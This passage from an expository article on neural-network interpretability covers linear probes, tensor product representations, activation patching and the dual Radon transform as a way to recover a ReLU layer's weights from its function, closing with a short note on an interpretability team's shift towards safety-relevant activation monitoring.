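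They first tested the account on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. The fitted model captured 94% of the variance in the networks' internal states. When they replaced the real states with the model's approximations, the networks still produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time, so the missing 6% of the variance had almost no effect on the output.

For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the model captured over 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models and over 60% in the three language models. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and on the number sequences both did worse at the same positions. Zhang and McCoy then repeated the patching experiment with activation differences that the model predicted. Across layers and token positions, the effects correlated at 0.9998 or higher with those of ordinary patching.

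This is strong evidence that the language models use something close to the predicted vectors, at least for this one sentence pattern, but weaker evidence for the tensor product itself. A given word in a given role always contributes the same vector, W vec(frᵀ), so apart from the constant b, the account is a special case of h = Az with one feature for each combination of word and role. The tensor product adds the claim that different combinations share parts. Zhang and McCoy tested this in an exploratory experiment by leaving some combinations out of the fitting, and found that the fitted model still approximated them.

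### Must a feature be linearly readable if the network uses it?

In the number-sequence results, linear probes couldn't read every position accurately in some of the recurrent networks, even though those networks never made a mistake. The later computation was therefore using information that a linear probe could not fully read.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers limits this. As we saw, a transformer scores the possible next tokens with a linear map, and its attention heads also use linear maps to copy information between tokens. Suppose that a feature can be read after one of these maps, L, so that for some fixed vector φ the number φᵀLh depends only on the feature's value. Setting v = Lᵀφ gives

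v·h = φᵀLh

so v is a linear probe for the feature on the activations before the map. Inputs with the same feature value can differ only in directions perpendicular to v.

The proof is short because it assumes most of the conclusion. It starts from a feature that is linearly readable after a linear map and shows that the feature was also linearly readable before the map. The proof does not cover features that a transformer uses only in its nonlinear parts. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the part of attention that decides which tokens to copy from. It also applies to the nonlinear layers between attention steps.

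A small transformer was trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual final matrix. In one run, the nonlinear network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear readout therefore allows a linear representation but doesn't require one. With an ordinary final matrix, that matrix would have been a successful linear probe.

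Saurez and colleagues also claim that the activation vector for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the corresponding feature. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which concerns the direction for reading a feature, not the direction for writing it. They tested the claim by using the vectors of class names to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without any training, the best attention head in LLaMA3-8B correctly classified 84% of animal descriptions and 83% of country descriptions. In GPT-2 Small, the best heads scored only 25% and 38%, compared with 17% and 20% for guessing. Reporting the best head overstates the method's accuracy, since a model has many heads and some will do well by chance.

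### Neurons and the dual Radon transform

The Radon transform describes the density p, which doesn't depend on the later weights, so it hasn't yet helped recover the computation. But a closely related transform describes what a layer of neurons computes.

A neuron with unit direction w, threshold t and activation function σ outputs σ(w·h − t). This varies only along w, so it is a ridge function, as Unser (2023), in *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform*, explains. A network with one hidden layer adds up such functions with output weights c₁, c₂ and so on:

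F(h) = c₁σ(w₁·h − t₁) + c₂σ(w₂·h − t₂) + …

If we let the number of neurons grow without limit, the sum becomes an integral over all directions and thresholds:

F(h) = ∫∫ c(w, t) σ(w·h − t) dt dw

For each direction w, we can combine the neurons with different thresholds into one profile, g(w, s) = ∫ c(w, t) σ(s − t) dt. Then

F(h) = ∫ g(w, w·h) dw

This is the backprojection step from CT. It is also called the dual Radon transform because it maps in the opposite direction from the Radon transform, turning a function of hyperplanes into a function of points by integrating over all the hyperplanes through each point. Logan and Shepp's smallest reconstruction is also a sum of ridge functions, but along the directions of the probes rather than those of the network's neurons.

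| | Reconstructing activations | Reconstructing a layer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| What we measure | how much of p lies on each hyperplane | the value of F at each point |
| What we want | p at each point | c for each hyperplane |
| How they are related | Radon transform | dual Radon transform, after combining thresholds |

### From the function to the weights

For ReLU neurons, it is easiest to see how to recover the neurons from F when the network is finite. Each neuron's output is zero on one side of its hyperplane w·h = t and rises linearly on the other, so F has a crease there. When h crosses to the side where w·h > t, the gradient of F changes by cw, where c is the neuron's output weight. The creases therefore locate the neurons' hyperplanes, and the changes in gradient give their output weights.

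Network B has creases along h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and h₁ + h₂ = 1. When h₁ and h₂ are positive, its gradient changes from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) across the crease h₁ + h₂ = 1. This is a change of (−2, −2), or −2√2 times the unit vector (1, 1)/√2. Network A has only the crease along h₁ + h₂ = 1, where its gradient changes by √2 times the same unit vector. So the function distinguishes the two networks, although no probe on the first layer can.

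The Laplacian, which adds up second derivatives, picks out all the creases at once. It is zero where F is flat or sloping steadily and has a spike of strength c on each crease. In the infinite network, the Laplacian of F is

ΔF(h) = ∫ c(w, w·h) dw

so it is exactly the dual Radon transform of c. Unser proves that taking the Radon transform of ΔF, and then multiplying each frequency ω by ½(2π)^(1−d)|ω|^(d−1), gives back

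½[c(w, t) + c(−w, −t)]

The filter is the one from filtered backprojection, and the Laplacian adds two more derivatives. At d = 4,096, the formula takes 4,097 derivatives in all, so small errors in F would ruin the answer.

### Different weights for the same function

The formula gives the average of c(w, t) and c(−w, −t) because (w, t) and (−w, −t) describe the same hyperplane. A crease doesn't show which side of the hyperplane the neuron is active on. If c is odd, meaning that c(−w, −t) = −c(w, t), the average is zero and the dual Radon transform of c vanishes.

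A small example is a network with three ReLU neurons in the plane, whose directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 120 degrees apart and whose thresholds are all zero. Since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, reversing all three directions changes the sum of the neurons' outputs by

w₁·h + w₂·h + w₃·h = 0

So the reversed network computes the same function, even though every neuron is now active on the opposite side. In general, changing c by an odd function may also add a constant and a linear term to F. Unser includes these terms separately.

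Unser describes the null space of the dual transform, the set of all functions that it sends to zero, as huge. If the total size of the weights is finite, the null space contains only odd functions, provided that we know F everywhere. But activations lie within some ball, and knowing F only there leaves much more freedom. In the plane, take neurons at every angle θ with thresholds from −T to T, and let c = cos 4θ. If h is within a distance T of the origin, the neurons in direction w contribute

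½(w·h + T)² cos 4θ

The squared term contains no harmonics in θ above cos 2θ and sin 2θ, so its product with cos 4θ integrates to zero over the circle. We could add all these neurons to a network without changing its output anywhere in the disc, though it would change outside. This c isn't odd, so the extra freedom goes beyond choosing the side on which each neuron is active.

The actual weights have even more freedom than c. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves its contribution unchanged. They also show that if gradient descent changes only the output weights, starting from zero, and fits the training data exactly, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among the many that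 fit. Someone who knew how the network was trained could use that knowledge to choose among the possible weights, but F alone doesn't provide it.

### What data the inversion needs

All of this starts from the values of F, not from probe readings. Histograms of probe readings on h give information about p, which is the same for networks A and B. To measure F, we have to intervene repeatedly, setting the activations to values we choose and recording what the later layers produce.

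Many functions fit a finite set of measurements, just as many fit a finite set of projections. Unser considers the functions that minimise the error on M data points plus a penalty on the total size of c. There can be many such functions, but all of them are mixtures, or limits of mixtures, of ReLU networks, each with fewer than M neurons and an added linear function. In one dimension, an algorithm can find the solution with the fewest neurons, but Unser says it is not known whether this extends to higher dimensions.

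The inversion also covers only one hidden layer, but most layers of a language model are followed by many others. A researcher who can set a model's activations often has its weights too, and so doesn't need to infer them. The harder task is to explain what the weights do. For years this was the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which tried to break networks down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had shifted its focus over the previous year, largely towards work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly.
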